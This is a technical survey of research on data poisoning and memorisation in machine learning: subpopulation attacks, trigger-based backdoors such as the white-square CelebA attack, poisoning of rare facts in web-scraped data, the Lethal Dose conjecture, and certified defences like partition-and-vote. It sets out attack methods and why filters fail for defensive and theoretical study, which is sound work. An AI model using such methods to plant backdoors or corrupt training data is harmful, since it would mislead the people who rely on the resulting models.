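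On ImageNet, the penalised network memorised less and was more accurate. This refutes the view that more memorisation is always better, but that view is not part of the long-tail theory. The theorems compare a learner with the best possible one, and a network that gets almost a third of its test images wrong has other weaknesses that a penalty might correct. The penalty also left some memorisation in place. When it was applied to the last layer, part of the memorisation moved into earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised every layer, memorisation fell throughout the network and the gain in accuracy vanished.

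An older objection comes from experiments by Arpit and colleagues in 2017. They found that some forms of regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated models) reduce a network's ability to fit random labels with little effect on its accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks were still memorising a good deal, because they fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test data. Testing only a network's final layer can also hide memorisation. When Feldman and Zhang took a network already trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained just that layer on random subsets, only 38 images had high memorisation scores, but the rest of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers.

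*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) extends a line of work proving that a model whose parameters depend only weakly on its training set performs about equally well on training data and new data. These results bound the gap between the two, not the accuracy on either, so accurate learning may still require memorisation. A model that ignores its training data has no gap but is useless. On long-tailed data, a learner can close the gap by doing worse on the rare training examples without doing any better on new ones.

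Given these objections, the extent to which accurate learning requires memorisation depends on what "memorisation" means. The claim is most secure when memorisation is measured by the memorisation score. If rare cases make up enough of the data and nothing else reveals their labels, a near-optimal learner must have high scores on many of them. Becker and colleagues object that the score measures how unusual an example is. Two near-identical photographs unlike anything else in the data both get low scores, even if the network has memorised them. This is a fair criticism of the score as a general measure, but it does not affect the theorem, which applies the score to examples without near-duplicates.

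Under the information-based definition, the claim that accurate learning requires memorisation holds more narrowly. The proofs show that a model must retain irrelevant details for particular kinds of cluster, and that the amount falls as the number of examples from the cluster grows. They do not show that those details are easy to extract, although Brown and colleagues successfully attacked small models trained on synthetic data. There is no comparable theorem here for verbatim reproduction of text, and a model can correctly answer that Marander was born in Graz without being able to reproduce the page that said so.

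The case that accurate learning requires memorisation is weakest for the ability to fit random labels. Becker and colleagues compared this ability with the memorisation score image by image on CIFAR-100 and found a correlation of only 0.08. Reducing one may therefore leave the other largely unchanged.

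## Can a learner tell a rare honest example from a poisoned one?

Memorising rare examples improves accuracy only if those examples are honest. Suppose only a subpopulation's own examples reveal its label, as with Marander's birthplace. The training set has l honest examples of it and b false ones, which all carry the same wrong label and otherwise look genuine. A learner that follows the majority is reliably right only when l exceeds b. When l equals b, it has to guess, as with the Graz and Linz pages. One false example is therefore enough to cancel out a singleton, the kind of example an accurate learner has to memorise.

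### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a learner has 10,000 training examples, and there are so many possible labels that a guess is almost never right. Each example is equally likely to come from a common group or a rare one. There are 50 common groups, each with a probability of 1%, and 5,000 rare groups, each with a probability of 0.01%. Each common group therefore has about 100 training examples. The number from each rare group roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so about 37% of rare groups have no examples, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more.

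| False examples the answer must survive | Honest examples needed | Rare groups with enough | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63.2% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.0% | 54.0% |

The common groups contribute 50 percentage points in every row. The table counts a tie as a failure; if the learner broke ties by tossing a coin, the last two accuracies would be 72.4% and 58.6%.

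A learner could protect itself against single insertions by ignoring any label it has seen only once, but its accuracy would then be 63.2% even without an attacker. Feldman's excess-error bound describes this kind of loss. If the learner does use labels it has seen only once, an attacker can also choose its answers for the roughly 1,840 rare groups that supplied no honest examples, although the learner would have got those groups wrong without the attack.

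The table describes attacks on one test input at a time. An attacker with a single false example can corrupt predictions for only one rare group, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. To lower overall accuracy to 63.2%, the attacker would have to add a false example to each of the roughly 1,840 groups with exactly one honest example, and these additions would make up nearly 16% of the enlarged training set. Rare groups are therefore much more vulnerable to an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer than to one who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy.

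The example assumes that groups share no information, that false examples look like honest ones, and that the attacker knows the target. It also fixes the amount of data. With 100,000 examples from the same groups, a rare group would have ten on average, and 99.95% of rare groups would have at least the two needed to withstand one inserted false example.

### Attacks on whole subpopulations

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced attacks that aim to make a model wrong about one group of similar inputs without changing its behaviour on other inputs. These attacks fall between instance-targeted and indiscriminate poisoning. Unlike backdoor attacks, they need no trigger, because the model gets ordinary members of the group wrong. The attacker can only add training examples and cannot see the training set or the trained model, but has separate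 data from the same source.

They also proved a version of the majority-count argument. Their theorem covers binary classifiers that are "locally dependent", meaning they decide on each subpopulation as a whole, using only that subpopulation's examples. For any dataset of n examples drawn from k separate subpopulations, some attack with at most n/k false examples leaves every such learner with less than an even chance of returning the model it would otherwise have returned. The bound comes from the smallest subpopulation, which has at most n/k examples. If that subpopulation has probability α, fewer than 2αn false examples suffice with probability at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). With 10,000 examples and a smallest group of 1%, fewer than 200 false examples are practically certain to suffice.

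Jagielski and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 pictures into 100 clusters by how a trained network represented them, then added mislabelled pictures from one cluster at a time. With as many mislabelled pictures as honest ones, accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points, while accuracy on other pictures fell by only about 1.3 points. Groups defined by people's characteristics were usually harder to attack than clusters, but attacks on them could still succeed. In a model that predicted income from demographic records, accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when false records outnumbered honest ones two to one.

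The CIFAR-10 results do not exactly match what a majority count predicts. With half as many false pictures as honest ones, the five worst-hit of the 100 clusters lost 29.4 percentage points of accuracy, although a majority count predicts no loss. Doubling the honest count should have left no correct answers, but the loss was 62.7 points, hardly more than with equal numbers. A typical cluster lost less than these five. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found that vulnerability varied widely on the same kind of demographic records, even under attacks stronger than simple mislabelling.

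### When other groups supply the answer

The majority count matters less when a learner can work out a rare group's label from other data. Suppose, in the worked example, that a rule learned from the common groups gives the right label for 90% of the rare ones. A learner that applied the rule and ignored the rare examples would be 95% accurate, compared with 81.6% with no rule and no attacker. False examples in the rare groups could change its answers only by changing the rule.

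Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, found this kind of resistance in real models. They trained classifiers to detect toxic online comments, and flipped two-thirds of the labels in one group at a time, such as non-toxic comments that mention Buddhism. In groups of more than 5,000 comments, average accuracy fell by at least 82 percentage points. In groups of fewer than 200, it fell by between 1 and 13 points, depending on the model. If the classifiers had simply followed the majority label, accuracy would have collapsed in the small groups too, because false labels outnumbered true ones two to one in every group.

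Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models did not extend the false labels across the small groups. They saw a reason for this in a simpler experiment with points on a plane, where correctly labelled neighbouring groups held a simple classifier's boundary in place, while the boundaries of more flexible networks bent around the poisoned group. Their own theorem extends the majority argument from the smallest subpopulation to every subpopulation, but it assumes complete local dependence. They expect it to hold approximately when the dependence is strong, but have not proved this.

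Their result gives no reassurance about isolated facts. A model can learn to recognise an insult in a comment that mentions Buddhism from comments about other subjects, because the insult is much the same in both. It cannot learn where Marander was born from pages about other botanists, however many it sees.

### Difficult examples, honest and false

When honest examples are too few to outweigh false ones, a learner might still be able to detect the false ones. Many filters look for examples that are difficult for a model, because a wrong label usually conflicts with what the model has learned from other examples. But honest rare examples are also difficult, so these filters can flag them too.

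Research on accidental labelling errors shows that loss, a measure of how badly a model fits an example, becomes an unreliable sign of mislabelling in the long tail. *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) describes conflicting findings. One study found that mislabelled examples in rare classes often had higher losses, while another found that loss could not separate them from correctly labelled ones. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) instead measured how quickly a network forgets an example while it trains on other data. In a synthetic experiment, the network quickly forgot mislabelled examples from common groups, but it forgot mislabelled examples from rare groups about as slowly as correctly labelled rare ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes separating atypical examples from noise as a problem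 that the field has yet to confront.

Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2024), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested what happens when developers treat difficult examples as honest examples from minority groups and give them more weight. Group-robustness methods do this to raise accuracy on the group for which a model is least accurate, often without group labels. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a model, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times.

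The task in the main experiment was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of 162,770 celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.9% of the data. The researchers poisoned another 1% by taking photographs of people who were not blond, putting a white square in the corner and labelling them "blond". Just Train Twice picked out 96.7% of the blond men, 99.9% of the poisoned photographs and 9.8% of the rest.

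To isolate the effect of this mistake, the researchers ran the method again but manually kept the poisoned photographs out of the amplified set, leaving them in the training data at their normal weight. The backdoor then worked on only 0.3% of test photographs, compared with 97.7% when the method ran as designed. The abstract rounds this to a rise from 0% to over 97%.

The effect was less extreme on Waterbirds, a smaller dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. Amplification raised the success of the same kind of backdoor from 0.5% to 20.4%, and of a subpopulation attack from 0.8% to 31.4%. A second method, which looks for small clusters instead of misclassified examples, raised the backdoor's success from 0.4% to 15.8%. When the researchers repeated each selected Waterbirds example 20 times instead of 100, the backdoor's success rose to 66.6%.

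### What their impossibility result proves

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues add to these experiments a theorem about methods that select examples by loss. It covers two classes and one irrelevant two-valued attribute, such as the background of a bird photograph. The attacker takes examples from the group that is easiest for the model and flips their labels. If the model gives the right label an average probability of 0.95 in that group, it gives the flipped label 0.05. In effect, they assume that no honest group is as hard as the poison, which in this example means that the right label's average probability is above 0.05 in every group. They justify this assumption by the small number of poisoned examples.

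Let μ_c be the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels of an honest group, and μ_p the same average for the poison. The theorem further assumes that these probabilities vary independently around their averages with the same standard deviation σ. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}}-1}\;\cdot\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}$$

then a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random honest one with probability greater than 1 − ε. With averages of 0.45 and 0.05, a 90% guarantee requires σ to be no more than about 0.047, which is a demanding condition.

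Under these assumptions, the theorem rules out the common heuristic of amplifying every example above some loss, because this will usually amplify the poison before the minority examples. It leaves open whether some better use of loss could tell the two apart. If the poison reliably had the highest losses, a developer who knew this could discard those examples and amplify the ones with the next highest losses. An attacker could respond by choosing poison with slightly lower loss, and the theorem does not cover that contest.

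### Removing the poison and the minority together

Discarding difficult examples instead can block poisoning but reduce accuracy for minority groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested a defence called EPIc, which repeatedly removes examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. On a tenth of CelebA, it kept the backdoor's success rate at about 0.1%, but accuracy for the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped the defence from removing minority examples. Overall accuracy was about 94% either way, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the harm to the worst-served group.

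They then used EPIc on Waterbirds to decide which difficult examples Just Train Twice should not amplify. EPIc flagged more examples the longer it ran.

| Examples kept out of amplification | Worst-group accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.4% |
| Those EPIc flagged by epoch 5 | 73.4% | 6.7% |
| Those EPIc flagged by epoch 7 | 42.3% | 0.9% |
| Exactly the poisoned ones | 81.4% | 0.5% |

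Jagielski and colleagues had found a similar problem with a defence that clusters a network's internal representations. On a face-recognition dataset, the defence caught every poisoned example, but only by removing 25.7% of the training set. The attacked group still lost 18.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 22.2 without the defence.

### Planted features and natural ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector, whether based on difficulty or something else, can work without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to label photographs of other things as cats if they contained a hat. An honest dataset might have included the same cats in hats.

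Some features act as triggers even though nobody planted them. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a normally trained model classify the photograph as "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most of the backdoors attackers inject have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a formal theorem, but the logic is the same as for the two birthplace pages. If an attacker and an eccentric photographer would produce the same dataset, a learner cannot tell from the data alone which of them produced it.

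Existing defences therefore rely on assumptions that attackers can violate. Some assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones in a network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can choose examples that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Some certified defences assume that a model can be accurate using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic for real datasets, citing Feldman's work on the long tail.

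They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They estimated feature strength by training 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack, then removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one case). In all eight settings, accuracy on images with the trigger rose to at least 83%. In the first setting, it rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 points.

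That is good evidence that a suitable assumption can make backdoors detectable. However, the attacks poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data, far more than one false page in a web scrape. Honest rare examples can also have strong features, and Khaddaj and colleagues themselves cite a rare dog breed. The Graz and Linz pages would have about the same effect on a model's answer, so feature strength could not show which one to remove.

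### Evidence from outside the example

A developer often knows more about an example than its content and label. The indistinguishability argument does not apply to a filter that uses provenance (who published a page, where and when), looks for duplicates, or checks a claim's meaning against other documents.

Suppose Marander was born in either Graz or Linz, pages from a certain archive are right 99% of the time, anonymous pages are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the archive says Graz and an anonymous page says Linz, the probability of Graz is about 96%, even though each city still has one page supporting it, so the attacker now has to get a page into the archive.

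Removing duplicates would stop an attacker from succeeding just by copying one false page. In the worked example, a filter that reduced two false copies to one would raise the accuracy that survives the attack from 54.0% to 63.2%, as long as it did not merge honest examples. An attacker could respond by rewording each copy. A semantic check might reject the Linz page if it contradicted Marander's known family history, but for many rare facts there is nothing to check against.

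The experiments support such filters only indirectly. In the last row of the Waterbirds table, the researchers knew exactly which examples were poisoned and could both protect the minority group and defeat the backdoor. Most of the conflict in that experiment therefore came from not knowing which examples were poisoned. But the researchers had planted the poison themselves, so the result does not show that provenance or semantic checks would find it. A comment planted on a web page has a low estimated chance of reaching the final training data, but that does not show that these checks work either, because honest comments may be just as likely to disappear.

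Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking models against diverse, carefully annotated validation data, and note that their theorem covers only defences without human input. To do this check, the developer would need to know which groups an attacker might choose. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues discuss defences that compare training data with a trusted set of 10 to 1,000 clean examples. They expect an ordinary trusted set to contain too few minority examples and think a balanced one might work, but they did not test this. They also cite research suggesting that balanced sets are hard to assemble. In the worked example, 1,000 trusted examples chosen at random would include fewer than 10% of the rare groups.

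## How many poisoned examples can any learner tolerate?

When a learner can infer a group's label only from that group's own examples, the number of honest examples limits how many false ones it can withstand. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a similar limit for every task. They conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. A task that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn would tolerate about 100 poisoned examples among 100,000. The intuition is that a learner needs about n examples to understand the task, and once one example in n is poisoned, any n examples will probably include some poison.

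The formal statement concerns a single test input whose most likely label is y₀. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner predicts y₀ with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that for every learner and every training set size N, an attacker who knows the data distribution can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of a random guess by inserting and removing, in expectation, at most a constant times N/n examples. The conjecture has to exclude learners that ignore their data, because a model built to always answer "Graz" needs no examples and poisoning cannot change its answer.

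The number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate depends on the input, since some inputs are harder to learn than others. Wang and colleagues, for example, do not expect a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 8 to be equally vulnerable, because a 1 is usually easier to recognise.

### Two sources that look alike

The core of the argument is a comparison between two possible data sources, U and V, that require different answers on the same input. Let δ be the total variation distance between them. By the coupling lemma, a standard result, one can draw examples from U and V in pairs whose members differ with probability δ.

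Suppose first that nobody poisons the data. The chance that at least one of n such pairs differs is at most nδ. If none differs, the two training sets are identical, so the learner treats them identically. Its chance of giving any particular answer can therefore differ between U and V by at most nδ. A learner that is right 90% of the time under either source gives U's answer with probability at least 0.9 on data from U and at most 0.1 on data from V, so nδ must be at least 0.8.

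An attacker can use the same pairing to swap each of N examples from U for its partner from V. Most partners are identical, so this changes only δN examples on average, and the result has exactly the same distribution as N clean examples from V. A learner that would be right on clean data from V is therefore wrong on the poisoned data from U. If δ is 0.1%, a learner needs at least 800 clean examples to tell the sources apart, and an attacker who replaces about 1,000 examples in a million can make the sources indistinguishable.

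### Unrelated inputs

The conjecture fits best in a problem that Wang and colleagues call instance memorisation. There are m equally common inputs, each with one of k labels, and the label of one input reveals nothing about the label of any other. A learner that has seen the input can repeat its label, and otherwise it has to guess. With n clean examples, the best achievable accuracy on a given input is

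$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With 1,000 inputs and ten labels, reaching 90% accuracy takes about 2,200 examples. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the number of examples needed.

An attacker can defeat every learner on one of these inputs by deleting all of its examples, of which there are N/m on average. In a training set of 100,000, that means 100 deletions. N/n is about 45, so the conjecture holds here with a constant slightly above two. Doubling the training set would double the number of deletions needed, but they would still be 0.1% of the data. Marander's birthplace is an extreme case, because the data contain about as many unrelated facts of this kind as pages that state them, so deleting a single page is enough.

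### What is proved

Wang and colleagues prove matching limits for instance memorisation and for an easier problem, in which the learner already knows how the inputs are clustered and only has to learn which of k labels belongs to each cluster. In the easier problem, a learner needs on the order of k clean examples, and an attacker can defeat it by swapping two labels throughout a training set of N examples, which alters 2N/k of them on average. Wang and colleagues also analyse classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions. No general proof seems to have appeared since.

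The argument from total variation distance does not prove the conjecture. It shows that a learner needs at least about 1/δ clean examples, but the conjecture also requires that about 1/δ be enough. If the learner needs more, N/n is smaller than δN, the number of examples the attacker replaces. About 1/δ examples are enough for instance memorisation, because one honest example determines the answer, but not for tasks where each example is only weak evidence.

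A biased coin shows the difference. Suppose an input has the label 1 in 51% of cases and 0 in the rest. A learner that follows the majority needs about 4,100 clean examples to choose 1 with 90% probability, and no learner that treats the two labels alike needs far fewer. With N = 1,000,000 and n = 4,100, N/n is about 240. But the million examples contain about 510,000 ones and 490,000 zeros, so an attacker has to relabel about 10,000 of them just to produce a tie. If the label is 1 in only 50.1% of cases, the ratio of the number of relabelled examples to N/n is ten times larger, so no single constant can bound that ratio for every coin.

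Taken literally, then, the conjecture is too pessimistic about noisy labels. It is also too pessimistic about the bell-shaped clouds when two class centres are almost equally far from the test input, because Wang and colleagues give only a lower bound on n, and the true value is much larger. The conjecture is more plausible where clean labels are reliable, as they are in instance memorisation.

### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

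Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier defence by Levine and Feizi, comes close to the conjectured limit. The developer splits the training set into separate parts with a hash function, which assigns each example to a part based only on its content. The developer then trains one base model on each part, with no random choices that depend on other parts, and the models vote on every test input.

Suppose there are 11 parts, and the models vote 8 to 3 for one label over another. Inserting or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. Two such changes can narrow the vote to 6 to 5, but reversing it takes at least three, so the developer can certify that up to two insertions or removals would leave this prediction unchanged. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new example may go into a different part from the old one. In general, the certified number is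 half the gap between the top two vote counts, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable.

If a base learner is reliable with n examples, a training set of N examples is enough to train N/n voters. Suppose 90% of them vote for the right label and 10% for a single wrong one. The attacker has to change 40% of the votes, so the defence withstands about 0.4N/n insertions or removals. Under the conjecture, no defence can withstand more than some constant times N/n. If this is true and the developer uses the most efficient base learner, no other defence can beat this one by more than a constant factor.

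The coin example does not count against the defence itself. If every part contains a single example, the vote is an ordinary majority and withstands about 10,000 relabelled examples. With parts of 4,100 examples, the voters are reliable, but the vote withstands only about 100. Robustness depends on the winning margin divided by the size of a part, and this ratio can be higher for many unreliable voters than for fewer reliable ones.

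For rare facts, partitioning removes much of the benefit of memorisation. If a single page gives Marander's birthplace, only one of the 11 models is trained on it and the other ten have to guess. The certificate is large when many parts each contain enough evidence to answer the question, which is rarely true for rare facts.

### Data efficiency as a defence

Under the conjecture, a learner that needs half as many clean examples can tolerate twice as many poisoned ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They trained the base models with AutoAugment, which distorts training images according to preset rules so that the model learns more from each one. Compared with the original base models, these models reached about the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on GTSRB.

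The researchers used the savings to make more parts while keeping each base model about as accurate as before. At similar certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly, with a certificate against a given attack), the defence tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB. Rules designed for ImageNet worked as well on CIFAR-10 as rules designed for CIFAR-10 itself, so the gain did not depend on fitting the rules to the same pictures.

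Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to augmentation, but they also trained the new base models for 600 or 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200, with smaller batches and a lower initial learning rate. Some of the improvement may come from those changes. The certificates are valid either way, and the experiment supports the practical advice to look for learners that need less data.

The conjecture also implies that any defence much stronger than partitioning must contain a more efficient learner. Nearest-neighbour defences, which label an image by its most similar training images, had tolerated far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation in settings where low accuracy was acceptable. These defences measured similarity with hand-designed features based on the directions of edges. When Wang and colleagues built a base learner from the same features, partitioning became about as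 robust as the nearest-neighbour defences. This fits the idea that the nearest-neighbour defences' advantage came from prior knowledge about images rather than from a better way of combining votes.

Greater efficiency least protects the facts a model has to memorise, because no learner can perform instance memorisation reliably with many fewer than m examples.

### Rates for whole classes of models

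Tolerance can also be measured by the share of all test inputs that an attacker can make a learner misclassify. Hanneke and colleagues give a lower bound of order dη on this share, where d is the VC dimension and η is the poisoned fraction of the training data. If some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data, a suitable learner can keep its error to the same order.

The guarantee again comes from partitioning and voting. The learner splits n examples into about 7ηn parts, each with about 1/(7η) examples. An attacker who can replace ηn examples can spoil at most about a sixth of the parts. If fewer than a sixth of the models would have been wrong about an input without the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, and the majority vote is still right. A good learner trained on one part has an error of at most 7ηd. The share of inputs on which a sixth or more of the models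 are wrong is therefore at most six times that, or 42ηd.

To prove the matching lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues built a distribution with one common input and a long tail of d − 1 rare ones. Each rare input has a frequency of η/2 and a random label that the other labels do not reveal. It appears ηn/2 times on average, and at least half the time it appears no more than ηn times. In those cases the attacker can relabel every copy, and the learner can only guess the correct label.

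The theorem shows how the error grows but leaves its size very uncertain. The proven lower bound on the error is ηd/32, as long as that bound is below 1%. With a VC dimension of 10 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best guaranteed error is between 0.03% and 42%.

### Why noisy labels call for random choices

When no classifier is perfect, a learner that makes no random choices can fail badly. Suppose a learner must predict the next toss of a fair coin from a million earlier tosses. An attacker who has seen the next toss can change 1,000 of the earlier ones. The number of heads in a million tosses is usually within 1,000 of half a million, so the attacker can almost always make the majority differ from the next toss. A learner that predicts the majority is then wrong about 98% of the time, while a random guess would be wrong half the time.

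Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has such a weak point. If every toss landed the same way, any sensible learner predicts that side. As the coin's bias moves from always tails to always heads, the chance that the learner predicts heads rises continuously from zero to one, so at some bias it is exactly one half. At that bias, an attacker can almost always force either prediction by changing on the order of √n tosses, up to a logarithmic factor. As n grows, this becomes a smaller share of the training set.

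Deterministic learners can still achieve a weaker guarantee, in which their error is at most a constant C times the error of the best classifier, plus a term of order dη. This is useful when the best classifier is nearly perfect. However, C must be at least 2, so the guarantee is worthless when the labels are fair coin flips, because the best possible error is then 50% and the bound is at least 100%.

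*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that random choices remove this weakness. In the coin problem, the learner can pick about 1/η tosses at random and follow their majority. If 0.1% of the tosses are poisoned, it picks about 1,000, of which the attacker has changed one on average. The number of heads in 1,000 fair tosses typically differs from 500 by about 16, so one changed toss rarely decides the majority. The learner's error rises from 50% to about 52.5%.

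A learner that used an even smaller sample would be harder to poison but would more often pick the wrong side of a slightly biased coin. With about 1/η tosses, the damage from poisoning and the loss of accuracy from a small sample are both of order √η. No learner can do much better, because to be accurate on clean data, its chance of predicting heads must rise from near zero to near one as the coin's bias goes from ½ − √η to ½ + √η. Somewhere in that range, a shift of η in the bias must change the prediction with a probability of order √η, and an attacker with a budget of η can produce that shift.

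For general classes of models, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the optimal excess error, meaning the error above that of the best classifier, is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Small random samples are not enough here, because a complicated learner may change its output when a single example changes. For a finite class, their learner instead picks a classifier h at random, with probability proportional to

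$$e^{-tL_S(h)}$$

where L_S(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. An attacker who replaces a fraction η of the examples changes each of these shares by at most η, and so changes each classifier's weight by a factor of at most e^{tη}. A small t makes the choice more stable but gives bad classifiers more weight. For m classifiers, setting t to √(log m/η) balances the two costs at about √(η log m). For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small part of the data to choose a finite set of classifiers that represents it well.

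The guarantee survives even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits before choosing the poison. Suppose that on a given training set the method above would predict 1 with probability p. The learner can draw a single random number r between 0 and 1, and predict 1 if r is below p. Since poisoning can move p only slightly, it changes the prediction only when r falls in a narrow band around p. An attacker who knows r can tell whether an attack will work, but cannot make r fall in the band more often. (The learner draws r after the distribution is fixed, so the attacker cannot design the distribution around it.)

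With n clean examples and a VC dimension of d, the optimal error is of order d/n when a perfect classifier exists, and the optimal excess error is of order √(d/n) otherwise. Replacing n with 1/η gives the corresponding rates under poisoning, dη and √(dη). In the worst case, a learner facing a poisoned fraction η can therefore do about as well as it could with 1/η clean examples, however large its training set. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 0.1% poison and a VC dimension of 10 give an error of 1% when a perfect classifier exists and an excess error of 10% otherwise.

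These theorems describe the same trade-off between poisoned and clean data as the conjecture. They concern the worst distribution for each learner, while the conjecture concerns every distribution. For example, 1,000 changes can tip the majority vote if the coin is fair, but not if it comes up heads 51% of the time.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to affect many test inputs with the same poison. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) examines how much poison it takes to make ordinary training produce a particular bad model. In its setting, the attacker can add examples but not alter or remove clean ones.

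Training settles on a model where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. To produce a target model w, the poisoned examples must therefore cancel the average gradient g of the clean examples at w. In logistic regression, a standard method for classifying with a linear model, no example can contribute less than about −0.28 along w, however extreme it is. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples must then be at least

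$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w,g\rangle}{0.28},\,0\right\}$$

If the clean examples contribute 0.14, for example, the attacker has to add half as many poisoned examples as there are clean ones. No set of poisoned examples below this threshold can produce the target, but some set above it can if the attacker may use any inputs. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because an extreme enough example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. For neural networks, the attacker must still reach the threshold, but reaching it does not guarantee that any set of poisoned examples can produce the target.

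The threshold protects against one target model, but an attacker may do great damage without reaching it. Lu and colleagues first found bad models by altering a trained model's parameters directly, then tried to reproduce them with poisoned data. The table gives the fall in test accuracy in percentage points and the amount of poison as a percentage of the clean data.

| Model and data | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Target model itself | Estimated threshold |
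|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 115% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 129% |

The estimated thresholds use the two-class formula, which the researchers found a better guide in practice. The limit they prove for ten classes is about four times lower. For logistic regression, 10% poison is well below even this lower limit, yet it destroyed most of the model's accuracy.

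With 3% poison, an earlier attack had lowered accuracy in the same three cases by only 2.8, 1.1 and 5.5 points. These models had therefore seemed resistant partly because the attack was weak. However, the stronger attack could use pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues restricted it to the range of the clean images, logistic regression lost about 11 points at 3% poison instead of 23.

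Halder and colleagues calculate how much poisoning reduces accuracy, rather than whether a target is reachable. In their simplified model of training, the extra error on clean data converges to a fixed function of the poisoned fraction and the training settings. For a large enough dataset, the damage can therefore be predicted without knowing which examples were drawn.

### Data that resist poisoning

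Some datasets resist indiscriminate attacks without any defence. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran the leading attacks on linear classifiers, adding 3% poison to each dataset. The table shows the strongest attack on each of five datasets for support vector machines, a common kind of linear classifier.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase in error | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room for poison |
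|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish (dogs against fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam filtering) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in the direction the clean classifier uses to tell them apart. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes in that direction, and room for poison is the width of the region where the attacker may place examples. The figures for separation and spread cover only test examples that the clean model classifies correctly, which matters mainly for Adult. Compact classes that were far apart resisted the attacks, especially when there was little room for poison. Error on clean data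 was a poor guide to vulnerability, since Adult had the highest error but was hard to poison, while the filtered Enron data had the lowest error and were the easiest to poison.

Suya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage. The poisoned model minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data, so its total cannot exceed the clean model's on the same data. Since the loss they use is never smaller than the error rate, the poisoned model's error is at most the clean model's average loss on clean data plus ε times the largest loss the clean model can have on any permitted poisoned example, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. If the first loss is 0.05 and the second is 5, then 3% poison can raise the error to at most 20%. Well-separated, compact classes make the first term small, and restricting poisoned examples to a narrow region limits the second.

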